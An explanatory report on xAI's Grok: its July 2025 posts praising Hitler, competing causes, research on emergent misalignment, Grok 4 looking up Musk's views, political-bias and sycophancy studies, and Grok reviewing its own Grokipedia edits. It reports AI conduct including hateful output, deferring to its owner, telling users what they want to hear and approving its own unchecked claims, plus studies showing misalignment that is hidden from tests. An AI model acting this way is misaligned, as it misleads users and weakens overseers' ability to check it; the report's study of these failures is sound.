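Later versions of Grok resist this kind of pressure, at least under test conditions. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, an experiment from September 2026, had a simulated user tell several chatbots that the Nazis "get judged way too harshly by history". Grok condemned Nazism as strongly as the experiment could measure at every turn of the conversation. This is weak evidence about July 2025, because both the model and its instructions had changed, and the test used one polite sympathiser rather than a thread full of people competing to provoke an outrage.

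### Permission to offend, and the line that came back

The third line xAI blamed told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute had suspected something similar before xAI released its statement. "You turn the dial for politically incorrect," he told Czopek, "and you're going to get a flood of politically incorrect posts."

The phrase "politically incorrect" is the problem, because it describes how people will react to a statement, whether or not the statement is true. It covers unfashionable findings in economics as well as slurs, and Nazism is an extreme example. Whoever at xAI wrote the line probably had statements like the economic findings in mind, but a model learns the phrase from everything people have written with it, including many bigots' descriptions of their own views.

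The line published on 6 July was meant to deal with this by requiring good evidence, but the Hollywood thread suggests it may have been a weak safeguard. When a user asked Grok whether its remarks about Hollywood were true, it answered that they were "substantiated by extensive critiques", and in its next reply it said that critics "substantiate" the influence of Jewish executives. The similarity to "well substantiated" in the prompt may be a coincidence, especially since it is unclear whether the line was already in force. Still, the replies show how a model can satisfy the wording of such a condition by finding somebody who has made the accusation.

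xAI later restored the permission, which makes a partial natural experiment possible. In a natural experiment, events change one factor without a researcher's intervention, and an observer sees whether the outcome changes too. xAI removed the published line on the evening of 8 July. On 15 July, according to the *New York Times* analysis that The Decoder summarises, it went back to an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers. If that line alone had caused the posts, its return should have brought them back. The Decoder's list of Grok's blunders, which it drew up after the analysis appeared, includes no second outbreak.

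Grok 4 allows a similar comparison. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* points out that the model launched with the permission in its prompt just after xAI had removed it from Grok 3's. In the first week, xAI had to correct Grok 4's answer about its surname and its habit of looking up Musk's views, but the company reported no praise of Hitler in ordinary replies. BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reports that xAI apparently removed the permission in the mid-July update, which seems to contradict the *Times*. The two may be describing different products, since the *Times* examined the version on X and BusinessGhana describes the prompt for Grok 4.

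This is reasonable evidence that the published permission was not enough by itself to produce the posts, but it can't show more than that.

The line that returned was the published one, which demanded evidence, but xAI had blamed the older, blunter one. No comparable experiment exists for the older line, because xAI deleted it and there is no sign that it came back. By 15 July, xAI had also deleted the rest of the old instructions, replaced the model, added checks before release, and promised to block hate speech before Grok posted it. With such a filter, Grok could still write antisemitic replies without anyone outside the company seeing them.

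xAI also surrounded the permission with new precautions. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a paper on detecting ideological bias in language models, prints a Grok 4 prompt that contains the permission together with an order to reject any inappropriate earlier output by Grok that turns up in search results. A line that is harmless in that company could still have been harmful on 8 July, next to instructions to reflect the tone of the thread and to be afraid of nobody. The experiment leaves open whether the permission contributed, and how much.

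The timing within that week also favours xAI's account, though not decisively. The published line was in force for more than a day before the faulty update, and Grok praised Hitler only after the update. But a troll's post about dead children also drew a crowd of hostile users to @grok that Tuesday, and they might have got similar answers a day earlier.

Goedecke, a software engineer who writes about AI, thinks Musk wanted Grok to be more right-wing and the change went too far. He compares it with an OpenAI release of April 2025 that agreed with users' delusions because the company had overdone its attempt to make the model pleasant. The comparison is a useful description of how developers nudge a model and look at the result. But it explains what happened on 8 July only if Nazism lies further in the same direction as conservatism, which Grok's other behaviour makes doubtful. Zvi notes that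 in the same days Grok's answers still included the claim that Trump had gutted the National Weather Service and that people had died as a result.

### A persona learned in training

The remaining explanation concerns the model's weights. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that training a model to misbehave in one narrow area makes it misbehave in others, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to programming. It gave such answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on a broader set of 48. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

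The comparison suggests that the model had learned something about the kind of person who would write such code, as well as the code itself. One theory is that a model learns to imitate many sorts of people as it learns to predict text, and later training makes one of them, the helpful assistant, its default. On this theory, examples of bad conduct make a nastier character more likely. Researchers who looked inside a model found what *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes as a "toxic persona feature", a pattern of activity that appears when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made the misbehaviour worse, and weakening it reduced the misbehaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a similar result with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an openly available model, in which a pattern was present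 before fine-tuning. Suppressing that pattern during fine-tuning prevented the broad misbehaviour, and adding it to the original model produced it.

Under this hypothesis, xAI fine-tuned Grok some time before 4 July on replies meant to sound less "woke". Text that contains many such statements often comes from people who also hold much uglier opinions, so the model might have learned to write like those people rather than just to express a few conservative positions. The old instructions and the hostile threads would then have prompted it to write that way on 8 July. Zvi thought fine-tuning was the most likely explanation in the absence of a better one. He was only guessing about emergent misalignment in particular, but he believed it played at least some role.

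Some circumstantial evidence supports the fine-tuning explanation. Grok's answers had shifted before the published prompt changed, and Walls thought that Musk's posts implied fine-tuning. Musk had asked X users for "divisive facts" to train on, and xAI's guidance for its tutors warned against "woke ideology". Musk's complaint about garbage in the foundation model also concerned training, though he presumably meant the original training text, not anything xAI had added. None of this establishes that xAI fine-tuned the @grok model in early July, or what data it used if it did.

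The private chat window's good behaviour doesn't quite rule the hypothesis out, even though altered weights would affect every service that used them. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) demonstrates that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment without removing it, so that the model passes ordinary tests but misbehaves when a prompt resembles the material it was trained on. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), these remedies include mixing in harmless data and further training on harmless data. A Grok trained on combative X posts could therefore, in principle, be civil in a chat window and vicious in a thread. But a hypothesis that fits both good and bad behaviour is hard to refute, and the simpler account, that the public version received worse instructions, explains the contrast without it.

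Grok's change of tone on the evening of 8 July, when it condemned Nazism "unequivocally", is equally inconclusive. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned a model on six kinds of harmful material, including insecure code and bad medical advice. Some of the resulting models behaved badly and described themselves that way. Others gave harmful answers but identified as well-behaved AI systems. A model's description of itself is therefore poor evidence of whether it has acquired a bad character. Because the results varied, it is also risky to apply them to a commercial chatbot whose training is unknown.

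If researchers had the weights of Grok 3, which xAI hasn't released, they could look directly for a toxic persona and measure whether it became active in the 8 July threads. Emergent misalignment is a plausible contributor, but so far there is no direct evidence of it in Grok's case.

### Distrust of the media

The posts came about two days after xAI introduced the line about biased media. But xAI introduced that line together with the permission to be politically incorrect, and the old instructions arrived between that change and the posts, so the order of events doesn't show which of these was responsible. Many people blamed the line about biased media because it was new, political and public. The Listener's article, for example, argues that the altered prompt explains the meltdown more directly than Musk's complaint about manipulative users.

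The timing of xAI's other instructions suggests that telling Grok to distrust the media was not enough to cause the posts. The prompt that xAI published in May already told Grok not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. That instruction may have contributed to Grok's doubts about the Holocaust death toll, but Grok did not produce a wave of posts praising Hitler then. xAI also kept telling Grok to distrust the press after the July posts, so if distrust alone had caused the praise of Hitler, the praise should have continued. On 11 July, while xAI was preparing its apology, it instructed Grok to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", according to The Decoder. In mid-July, Grok 4's prompt still contained the line about biased media viewpoints, BusinessGhana reports.

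The content of the posts gives a further reason for doubt. Grok's scepticism about the Holocaust was a mistake about evidence, the kind that a rule against deferring to authorities might produce. But the reply naming Hitler as the man to deal with a troll expressed approval of something that it treated as having happened. Discounting newspaper reports doesn't lead to that approval, and the blamed lines on tone and offence are a much more likely explanation.

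Distrust could still have contributed indirectly. The old instructions told Grok to be extremely sceptical of mainstream authority and to give no links or citations in its replies. At about the same time, xAI had removed the warnings about X posts and search results. Grok had therefore been told to doubt the institutions that might have contradicted a claim about Jewish surnames, did not have to show where the claim came from, and was no longer warned about the people making it. Nobody outside xAI has the data to say how much this mattered on 8 July. Finding out would require running the same threads with the instructions on tone kept and every line about the media removed.

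## After July 2025: whose views Grok consulted and how its answers moved

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, the day after the @grok account praised Hitler. Users soon noticed that when they asked the new model for its opinion on a contested subject, it sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinion first. Jeremy Howard, a data scientist, posted a video of this. He had asked Grok which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and while the model worked, Gizmodo reports, a caption read "Considering Elon Musk's views". Grok went through 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages and answered "Israel". MacRumors adds that 54 of the 64 citations referred to Musk's views, so at least 25 of the web pages must have been about him as well.

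### One question, step by step

In *Grok*, Willison (2025) gives the full record of a similar run. He bought a month's subscription, typed "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict. One word answer only", and saw the behaviour on his first attempt.

Grok 4 shows its chain of thought and searches as it works. It first wrote that the question called for one word, that it had no personal opinions but was "built to seek truth", and that a search might help because the subject was controversial. It then searched the web for "Elon Musk stance on Israel Palestine conflict" and searched X only for posts by Musk containing the words Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. The searches returned ten web pages and 19 posts. Grok wrote that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence" and that it was looking at his views "to see if they guide the answer", then answered "Israel".

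A chain of thought may not accurately reflect why the model chose a particular word. The searches are stronger evidence because the software actually ran them, and both included Musk's name.

When another user asked the same question, Grok instead searched for its own earlier statements. The search returned pages from Al Jazeera, NPR and CNN, among others, and this time Grok answered "Palestine". This is what one would expect if the sources determined the answer, but two runs can't show that they did, because language models choose their words partly at random.

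The Decoder reports that Grok also searched for Musk's views when users asked about abortion, the First Amendment and immigration, but not when someone asked for the best type of mango.

### Why no instruction was needed

In February, xAI's prompt had contained a line protecting Musk from criticism. Willison looked for a similar line telling Grok 4 to consult Musk, but found none in its system prompt or the instructions for its search tool. Grok 4 readily repeated the system prompt when asked, and he got it to print the search instructions too.

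Willison therefore guessed that the behavior came from two facts the model already had: it was Grok 4, built by xAI, and Musk owned xAI. In his account, when the model was asked for an opinion it didn't have, it searched for Musk's. He thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended this. Another user's screenshot, in Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion*, fits his guess. In it Grok wrote, "As Grok, built by xAI, alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered."

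A small change of wording also supports the guess. When Willison replaced "who do you support" with "who should one support", Grok wrote a long comparison of both sides instead of the single word he had requested. The subject was just as controversial, but the question was no longer about Grok.

On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation. According to xAI, when a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, but that as xAI's product it should find out what xAI or Musk had said, "to align itself with the company". On 13 July, xAI had added a comment to the published prompt saying that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that a fix to the underlying model was "in the works". xAI evidently thought the habit came from the model, and it changed the prompt as a stopgap.

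In the new line of the prompt, xAI told Grok that its responses "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of earlier versions of Grok, Musk or xAI. If asked for its preferences, Grok was to give its "own reasoned perspective". This deals with the searches, but Grok had searched because it had no perspective of its own. Any perspective it now offers comes from its training text and fine-tuning, both of which xAI controls. Users could see Grok looking up Musk's posts, but they can't see a preference it picked up in training, so the fix makes any remaining deference to him harder to detect.

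### "All parties"

The prompt that allowed these searches also told Grok 4 that if a controversial question required a search, it should find "a distribution of sources that represents all parties/stakeholders" and assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. The @grok account had received a similar order on 6 July. *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* says that order covered current events, subjective claims and statistics.

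Musk is not a party to the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and a search restricted to his posts does not provide a distribution of sources. The model may not have applied the rule because the question, taken literally, was about Grok.

In the "who should one" run, the rule did take effect. Grok searched the web three times and X twice, and drew up a table with a column of arguments for each side and a third column headed "Balanced/Substantiated Reality". There it cited the BBC and Britannica on the history of the two peoples' claims, *Time* and the Pew Research Center on how each side governs, c4israel.org, a pro-Israel site, on security, and two X accounts on values.

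Grok still relied on established institutions, including a broadcaster Musk had objected to, but it gave an advocacy site and two X users the same standing. xAI's instruction did not prevent this, because it requires Grok to consult every party without specifying how much weight each should get. Wikipedia's neutrality rule requires significant views to be represented in proportion to their support in reliable sources. xAI's approach may be fair when the parties disagree about values, but when they disagree about how many people died, Grok still has to choose whose count to use after consulting them all, and its only guidance is a warning about the media.

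### The same 41 questions under different prompts

*The New York Times* reran xAI's old prompts with 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The results also showed how far the changing instructions had moved Grok's answers.

The effect is clearest on the question about political violence, which Grok had declined to answer under the 16 May prompt. Under the 6 July prompt, The Decoder reports, it answered that "data and analysis" associated the left with more violent incidents, though the reporters had given it no new data. In June the live account had said that right-wing violence was both more frequent and more deadly, so the new answer contradicted the earlier claim about frequency.

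By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Its answers on social questions such as abortion and discrimination still leaned left, which the *Times* took as a sign that Musk could control little through the system prompt alone. But some social answers changed sharply. On 8 July Grok said there were "potentially infinite" genders, and by 11 July it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said that scientifically there were two.

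The reporters also compared these answers with those from the version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses, which doesn't have these instructions. On the same questions, the business version's answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The Decoder concludes that the slant of the public version was a deliberate editorial choice. The comparison is good evidence that the instructions caused the slant, but weaker evidence that xAI intended it, because an instruction can have effects its writer didn't foresee, as xAI had learned that same week.

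An answer that moves from the left to the centre counts as a rightward move, even though it does not end up on the right. An observer who thinks the original answer was biased would call the change a correction. The test also cannot isolate the effect of distrusting the media, because xAI changed several instructions at once.

### Even-handed in one test, right-leaning in another

Four months later, Grok did very well in a test by Anthropic, one of xAI's competitors. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, most of them from American politics. Each pair consisted of requests from opposite political sides, such as one for an essay defending the Democrats' health policy and one for an essay defending the Republicans'. A model scored well if it gave both sides the same depth, engagement and quality of evidence. Grok 4 almost never refused a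 request and was even-handed 96 per cent of the time. That put it just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 97 per cent, and about level with Anthropic's own models, at 94 and 95. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66.

One of Anthropic's models did the grading, which is less of a concern because Grok did not lose. GPT-5 graded a sample and agreed with the Anthropic model about even-handedness 92 per cent of the time. Anthropic also ran Grok 4 with its published system prompt, which in July had included the line about biased media. If the line was still there in November, it did not stop Grok from treating left and right alike.

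The test, however, measures whether a model serves both sides equally well, which it can do whatever its own position. To find that position, a researcher has to ask for it. In July 2025 Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI software, had four models rate political statements on a seven-point scale. Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs* puts all four left of centre, with Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 closest to neutral. It also reports that Grok was the most likely to take maximalist positions and to disagree when the other models agreed.

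These results are compatible, because a near-neutral average can come from moderate answers or from extreme left-wing and right-wing answers that cancel out. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) describes earlier evidence on Grok as mixed, since some evaluations place it with the left-leaning majority of models, while in one it was the only right-leaning model out of eight.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* is the best account so far of how an average can mislead. Its author, the political scientist Joan Timoneda, tested Grok 4.3 and five other systems in 2026. A simulated user first chatted about a subject and revealed a political view in passing, then asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two AI models scored every answer from 0 to 10 and recorded refusals separately.

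On abortion, where 0 means illegal in all cases, Grok 4.3 declined to take a position 85 per cent of the time. When it did take one, it gave strongly liberal users an average answer of about 4, near the centre, and agreed with strongly conservative users, giving them an average of almost exactly 0. During the earlier small talk, Grok was the only one of the six systems that argued against the user, telling strong liberals that abortion needed restricting. Such studies commonly count refusals as 5, which would make Grok look centrist.

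The pattern rests on only 122 answers and could disappear under the most pessimistic assumptions about what Grok would have said when it refused to answer. But a related result appeared on gun control, which the user had not mentioned before. Only Grok's answers about guns varied with what the user had said about abortion, so Grok seems to have inferred the user's general political outlook and adapted to it.

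Climate change is a better test of whether Grok defers to authorities, because there is a scientific consensus on it. Asked without any prior conversation, Grok 4.3 scored 9.6 out of 10 for agreement with that consensus. After a conversation with someone strongly sceptical, the score fell to 6.8. Most of its answers to sceptics accepted that humans cause climate change but played down how serious it is, while about a quarter called the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. ChatGPT's model, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral barely changed their answers, and Google's Gemma often declined to answer sceptics. Grok's answers moved back towards the consensus when the user pressed, which would be odd if it were simply telling users what they wanted to hear.

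Some of this is ordinary sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user because human raters prefer agreeable answers. All six systems agreed with the user about whether pineapple belongs on pizza, Grok most of all. But sycophancy alone would have made Grok agree with liberals about abortion too, as Grok 3 had done. When Timoneda ran the same script on Grok 3 in February 2026, its answers to strongly liberal users who pressed it twice averaged 9.2. With refusals counted as 5, the two versions' averages are 5.1 and 4.7, so comparing only the averages would show almost no change.

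Timoneda can't say whether xAI intended the difference. It matches Musk's stated aims, which suggests intent, but it could also be a side effect of other training decisions. Timoneda queried Grok through its API, which gives programmers direct access to a model. If the API omits the instructions used in the public app and the @grok account, as xAI's business version did in the *Times* test, then the lean in Grok 4.3 comes from its training. That would be a change from July 2025, when the version without instructions was the neutral one.

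Much of the disagreement between these studies therefore arises because "Grok" is several products, which xAI keeps changing, and the rest comes from what each researcher counted. Grok 4 could argue both sides equally well when Anthropic tested it in November 2025, while Grok 4.3 could still give a conservative and a liberal different answers in July 2026.

### How @grok compares with professional fact-checkers

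Most people who want Grok to settle a dispute ask it about a particular post. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reports that "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to Grok's account in the six months after its integration into X. Renault, Mosleh and Rand, in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected about 1.67 million fact-checking requests from February to September 2025, made to Grok and to Perplexity, a rival AI service with its own account on X.

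On a sample of 100 posts, @grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5 per cent of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64 per cent of the time. The gap was statistically significant, but the versions of Grok that the researchers queried through the API did better and were not significantly worse than the humans. In later results from the same team, on 188 posts, Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker almost as often (57.9 per cent) as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3 per cent).

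It is unclear why the public account did worse than the API. The account replies mid-thread and under xAI's instructions, either of which could lower its accuracy, but the versions may also have differed in other ways. The eight months studied include the prompt changes of May and July, so an average over the whole period can't show whether any of them made @grok less accurate. Comparing its verdicts before and after 6 July would be a first step toward finding out.

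@grok rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones, even though Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to ask it for a fact-check. Perplexity showed the same pattern, as did professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary raters in earlier research. Grok's verdicts still looked a lot like the media's, although xAI had instructed it for months to be wary of the media.

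Grok may agree with professional fact-checkers partly because it reads their work. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested several chatbots on false claims and found errors in Grok's replies. But Grok correctly debunked two of the claims by citing Full Fact's articles, once these were online. When a chatbot retrieves a fact-checker's work, its agreement with fact-checkers is partly copying, and gives little evidence of how Grok would handle claims nobody had checked.

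Evidence from 2026 is less direct, because it compares Grok with another AI system. For *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) gathered 47,899 requests from January and February. Of the posts that @grok judged either true or false, it judged 51.4 per cent true. Perplexity's model then assessed a sample of the same posts and, where it could reach a conclusion, agreed with 84 per cent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 per cent of its "false" ones. Renault and his colleagues had found that the two bots agreed on only 52.6 per cent of posts. Grok may have improved, but the newer figures exclude posts on which Perplexity couldn't decide or Grok gave a mixed verdict, which are the posts where two systems are most likely to disagree.

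Wack and Warren also found that 30.4 per cent of @grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8 per cent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the remaining 9.8 per cent gave a verdict with no evidence. In most of these replies, readers couldn't tell whether Grok had relied on Reuters, a government agency or a stranger on X, whereas Wikipedia readers can follow the citations.

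Only 3.3 per cent of the posts that users asked Grok about displayed a Community Note, so readers often had no second opinion beside Grok's. Indicator cites research by Zhou and Hou, who found that participation in Community Notes fell in the three months after Grok's launch, compared with the earlier trend. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault, Mosleh and Rand found that AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional ones do, although reactions split along party lines when participants knew that the fact-check came from Grok.

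### What the published prompt says about sources

As of 15 July 2025, Grok 4's published instructions were to look for sources from all parties, assume that subjective viewpoints in the media were biased, and base its responses on independent analysis. Read literally, the instruction about the media applies to opinions, such as a columnist's, but not to a newspaper's factual reporting. It is therefore narrower than Musk's complaints and the May 2025 prompt, which warned against deferring to mainstream authority in general.

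xAI went further in a rule from the same week. To stop Grok from calling itself MechaHitler, the company told it that on questions about its own identity, behaviour or preferences, "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted". Willison notes that xAI later added the words "even when asked". The rule solves the surname problem, but it excludes accurate reporting as well as jokes. If a user asks Grok why it praised Hitler, the question is about its behaviour, so under the prompt Grok is supposed to avoid searching and rely on its existing knowledge of itself.

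Anthropic's test in November 2025 used the prompt file that xAI had edited for this purpose, so xAI was still publishing the file under the same name four months later. It is unclear how well the file describes newer versions such as Grok 4.3. xAI still listed its collection of prompts as public in September 2026, but Willison wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major AI company publishing the system prompts for its chat products. A year earlier, the list of companies doing so had also included xAI.

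## How Grokipedia is written and maintained

The prompts that xAI published cover how Grok answers users in conversation. Since October 2025, Grok has also written an encyclopedia, Grokipedia. A mistake in an article lasts longer than one in a conversation, because every reader sees the same text until Grok changes it.

### From a conference remark to 885,279 articles

The idea for Grokipedia came up in September 2025 at a conference run by the All-In podcast. Musk was on stage with David Sacks, one of the podcast's hosts and the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, Musk explained how Grok worked through Wikipedia and other sources to get more complete knowledge of the world. Sacks suggested that xAI publish the result as "Grokipedia". "Wikipedia is so biased, it's a constant war," he said. By the end of the month, Musk had announced that xAI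 was building it.

Musk then postponed the launch. California Insider's *Elon Musk Launches AI-Powered Grokipedia as Rival to Wikipedia* reports that on 21 October he said xAI needed to do more work "to purge out the propaganda". He didn't say whether he meant excluding certain sources, rewriting certain subjects or changing Grok's instructions for every article. The site wasn't public yet, so outsiders can't compare the released version with an earlier one.

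Version 0.1 went online on 27 October with 885,279 articles, about an eighth of the number in the English Wikipedia. Some carried a notice that the content was "adapted from Wikipedia". Forbes found copies of Wikipedia's articles on AMD, Lamborghini and the PlayStation 5. Fortune explains that Wikipedia's licence lets anyone copy and adapt the text, even for profit, provided they credit the source and let others reuse the new version on the same terms. Grok wrote other articles anew, and xAI put these under its own, more restrictive licence. The notice is therefore a rough guide to how an article was produced, though Grok may also have drawn on Wikipedia for articles without it.

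Grokipedia is thus partly a content fork, a new work that starts from a copy of another. On 31 October Musk said the copying was intentional, because the team had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's top million articles and change them. The launch total roughly fits his account, with an unexplained shortfall of about 115,000 articles. If his account is right, Wikipedia's volunteers had chosen most of the subjects, and their wording remained wherever Grok did not change it. Later comparisons found that many of the articles closely resemble Wikipedia's, while a considerable number diverge.

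The site had over 5.6 million articles by early 2026 and over 6 million by August, so most of its current articles are not from that first million. xAI has not described how Grok chose or wrote the rest. Musk said in November 2025 that the site had a "long way to go". Once it is "good enough", he plans to rename it Encyclopedia Galactica, after the fictional reference work in Isaac Asimov's novels.

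### How a correction gets into an article

Readers can't edit Grokipedia. According to the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), registered members can suggest changes, and Grok reviews them. In the first weeks, PolitiFact found no way for readers to see which edits Grokipedia had made, and it was unclear whether Grok or a person corrected the errors. With version 0.2, on 21 November, xAI clarified that Grok both reviews the suggested changes and makes the ones it approves.

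To suggest an edit, a reader highlights a passage and fills in a form. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) describes a queue in which each suggestion starts as "in review", becomes "approved" or "rejected", and, if approved, ends as "implemented". Each article has a public log of suggestions and their outcomes. In the first months after launch, the median suggestion got a decision in about three minutes.

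Suggesting an edit to Grokipedia works well for a simple fact. In late September 2026, The Verge suggested adding the release date, 6 October, to the article on the video game *Gears of War: E-Day*. Grok accepted the suggestion, according to the Turkish report *Grokipedia aylar sonra yeniden harekete geçti*, published by Mynet. On Wikipedia, the same reader would normally have added the date and a citation without needing approval. Other editors would have seen the change in the page's history and could have reversed it. Wikipedia mostly checks changes after publication, while Grokipedia checks them before, but for a release date both methods should produce the same article.

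The difference matters more when someone has to weigh evidence. Charlie Savage, a reporter at *The New York Times*, wrote a blog post about errors in his Grokipedia entry. A volunteer who goes by Belmont offered to put the post to Grok. She was an experienced Wikipedia editor and had already submitted more than 100 suggestions to Grokipedia. She asked Grok to review the post, "confirm that what Savage says is accurate" and make any necessary corrections (Savage, 2026, *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News*).

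The request left Grok to decide whether Savage was a reliable source on his own career, what would count as confirmation, and how much of the article to rewrite. On Wikipedia, written rules cover such cases. A person's own website can support routine facts about that person, but not claims about other people. Wikipedia's editors often apply the rules badly, but Savage could cite the rule and argue that they had misapplied it. He would have had to guess which arguments Grok might accept.

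Grok's decisions can also depend on how a suggestion is worded. Techyes' *Grokipedia update editing mess* describes a suggestion that Grok rejected at length as unnecessary. Grok then accepted a similar request in different words and added the kind of information it had just called unnecessary. One pair of requests can't show how often this happens, but it gives anyone whose suggestion is rejected an obvious reason to reword it and try again. People on Wikipedia also take the same request to different editors, but other editors can see them doing it.

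The form attaches each suggestion to a highlighted passage, so it is poorly suited to merging two articles or separating two people. In November 2025 The Chenab Times, an Indian news site, reported that Grok had rejected a request to fix duplicated articles about Chenab because the request's scope was "too broad". A year later Adair, the journalist who founded PolitiFact, found two Grokipedia articles about himself. *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) reports that one of them mixed up his career with that of a baseball coach who has the same name. Adair credits the site with finding details in obscure parts of the internet, and thinks Wikipedia could learn from this.

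Wikipedia editors who disagree about a change argue on the article's talk page, where anyone can read and join the discussion. According to *25 anos da Wikipédia*, in the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante, articles make up only about 10 per cent of the pages on the English site, and most of the rest are discussions and other internal pages. If the editors can't reach a consensus, they can ask uninvolved editors to comment or take the dispute to a public noticeboard. An elected arbitration committee handles the worst conduct disputes but doesn't rule on what an article should contain. Volunteer administrators can lock a page or block an account, and Techyes found no clear sign that Grokipedia had anything similar.

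This is slow and often unpleasant. Superinteressante describes "edit wars" so hostile that editors get banned. Someone who wants to fix a birth date on Grokipedia avoids all that, and may get a written reason for the decision within minutes, which is more than many Wikipedia editors provide. But they can appeal the decision only to Grok. Other readers can see it in the log, but if they disagree, they can only submit another suggestion. It is also uncertain how far Grok's written explanation accounts for its decision, for the same reason that its chain of thought may not account for its answers in chat.

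### Grok's suggestions to itself

By early 2026 most suggestions came from Grok itself, according to an analysis of Grokipedia's edit records by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, published in CJR as *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). Grok's suggestions had risen sharply in December and now made up more than three-quarters of the total. Grok accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70 per cent of those from humans. If these rates also held in the months when Grok made the most suggestions, about three-quarters of the accepted changes also came from Grok.

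DiResta and Robertson later counted suggestions on a different set of pages and attributed 57.8 per cent to Grok's automated accounts. Their figure is probably lower because it also covers the months after Grok stopped making suggestions.

Grok does not approve every edit it proposes. When Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez refused an interview with the Fox News host Jesse Watters, Grok suggested adding this to her article, then rejected the suggestion because it would "dilute focus on notable events with transient social media engagement". A sensible human editor might well have done the same.

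The review is still a weak check on facts. Grok can propose a false claim and then approve it, because the reviewer learned from the same training text as the proposer. On 31 January 2026, a day after the US government released another batch of files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, Grok suggested adding to Musk's article that the files had never mentioned Musk, though the new batch mentioned him several times. CJR doesn't report whether Grok accepted the suggestion. The decision was Grok's, whereas on Wikipedia a volunteer who had read the files could have reversed such an edit.

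CJR also observes that Grok's suggestions seem to draw on trending topics and daily news on X. News also influences what Wikipedia's volunteers work on, but they follow many outlets and have many interests. Ryan McGrady, who studies internet platforms at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, called Grokipedia "unambiguously one person's encyclopedia project". That somewhat overstates what the records can show, since CJR says it is unclear how much Musk can affect Grok's decisions. But one company owns X, the model that proposes and judges the changes, and the site that publishes them.

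### The rewrite, the halt and the restart

On 14 March 2026 Grok seems to have rewritten articles across the whole encyclopedia, which damaged the record of earlier corrections. Each suggested correction was tied to a passage that a reader had highlighted. When the rewrite changed the passage, the software could no longer find it. It then marked suggestions as "rejected" even though Grok had accepted them, with the message "Highlighted section not found".

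DiResta and Robertson discovered this by comparing the live site with the Tow Center's archive. The archive lists ten approved suggestions from launch week for the article on the actress Prunella Scales. Nine now appear as rejected, although the article seems to include the requested changes. Using the current log to estimate how often Grok accepts corrections would therefore give too low a figure.

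Grok stopped deciding on users' suggestions six weeks after the rewrite. DiResta and Robertson first noticed that some suggestions had been waiting for more than six weeks, and wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects. To test this, they suggested an uncontroversial fact, that SpaceX had recently sold shares to the public for the first time. Grok made no decision on it, or on the same suggestion from other users, some of whom had submitted it on 13 June, the day after the sale.

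The two researchers then collected 34,519 pages containing 225,496 suggestions and found no decisions from the previous three months. On the ChatGPT article, Grok had approved twelve suggestions on 24 April and ruled on none since. To check whether Grok was still revising articles without recording it, they also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after that date. The body text was the same in every one. The sample is a tiny share of six million articles, but at least a few of the 480 should have changed in three months if Grok had still been editing normally.

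DiResta was not a neutral observer, since she had complained in *The Atlantic* about falsehoods in her own Grokipedia entry, but the queue was public and other users had noticed the same thing. One frequent contributor wrote in mid-June that reviews had been stuck for more than 50 days, which also suggests that the problem began in late April.

xAI gave no reason for the halt. Grok's own suggestions had already ended in stages between March and mid-April, before the reviews stopped, which looks more like a planned shutdown than a sudden fault. DiResta and Robertson also rule out a flood of spam. They point out that 97 per cent of the suggestions had a tag marking them as factual updates, and that Grok had been approving 76.5 per cent of these. The tag is weak evidence, since it describes the type of change and not its quality, and the Tow Center had found spam, vandalism and political manipulation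 among the suggestions. The approval rate is more convincing.

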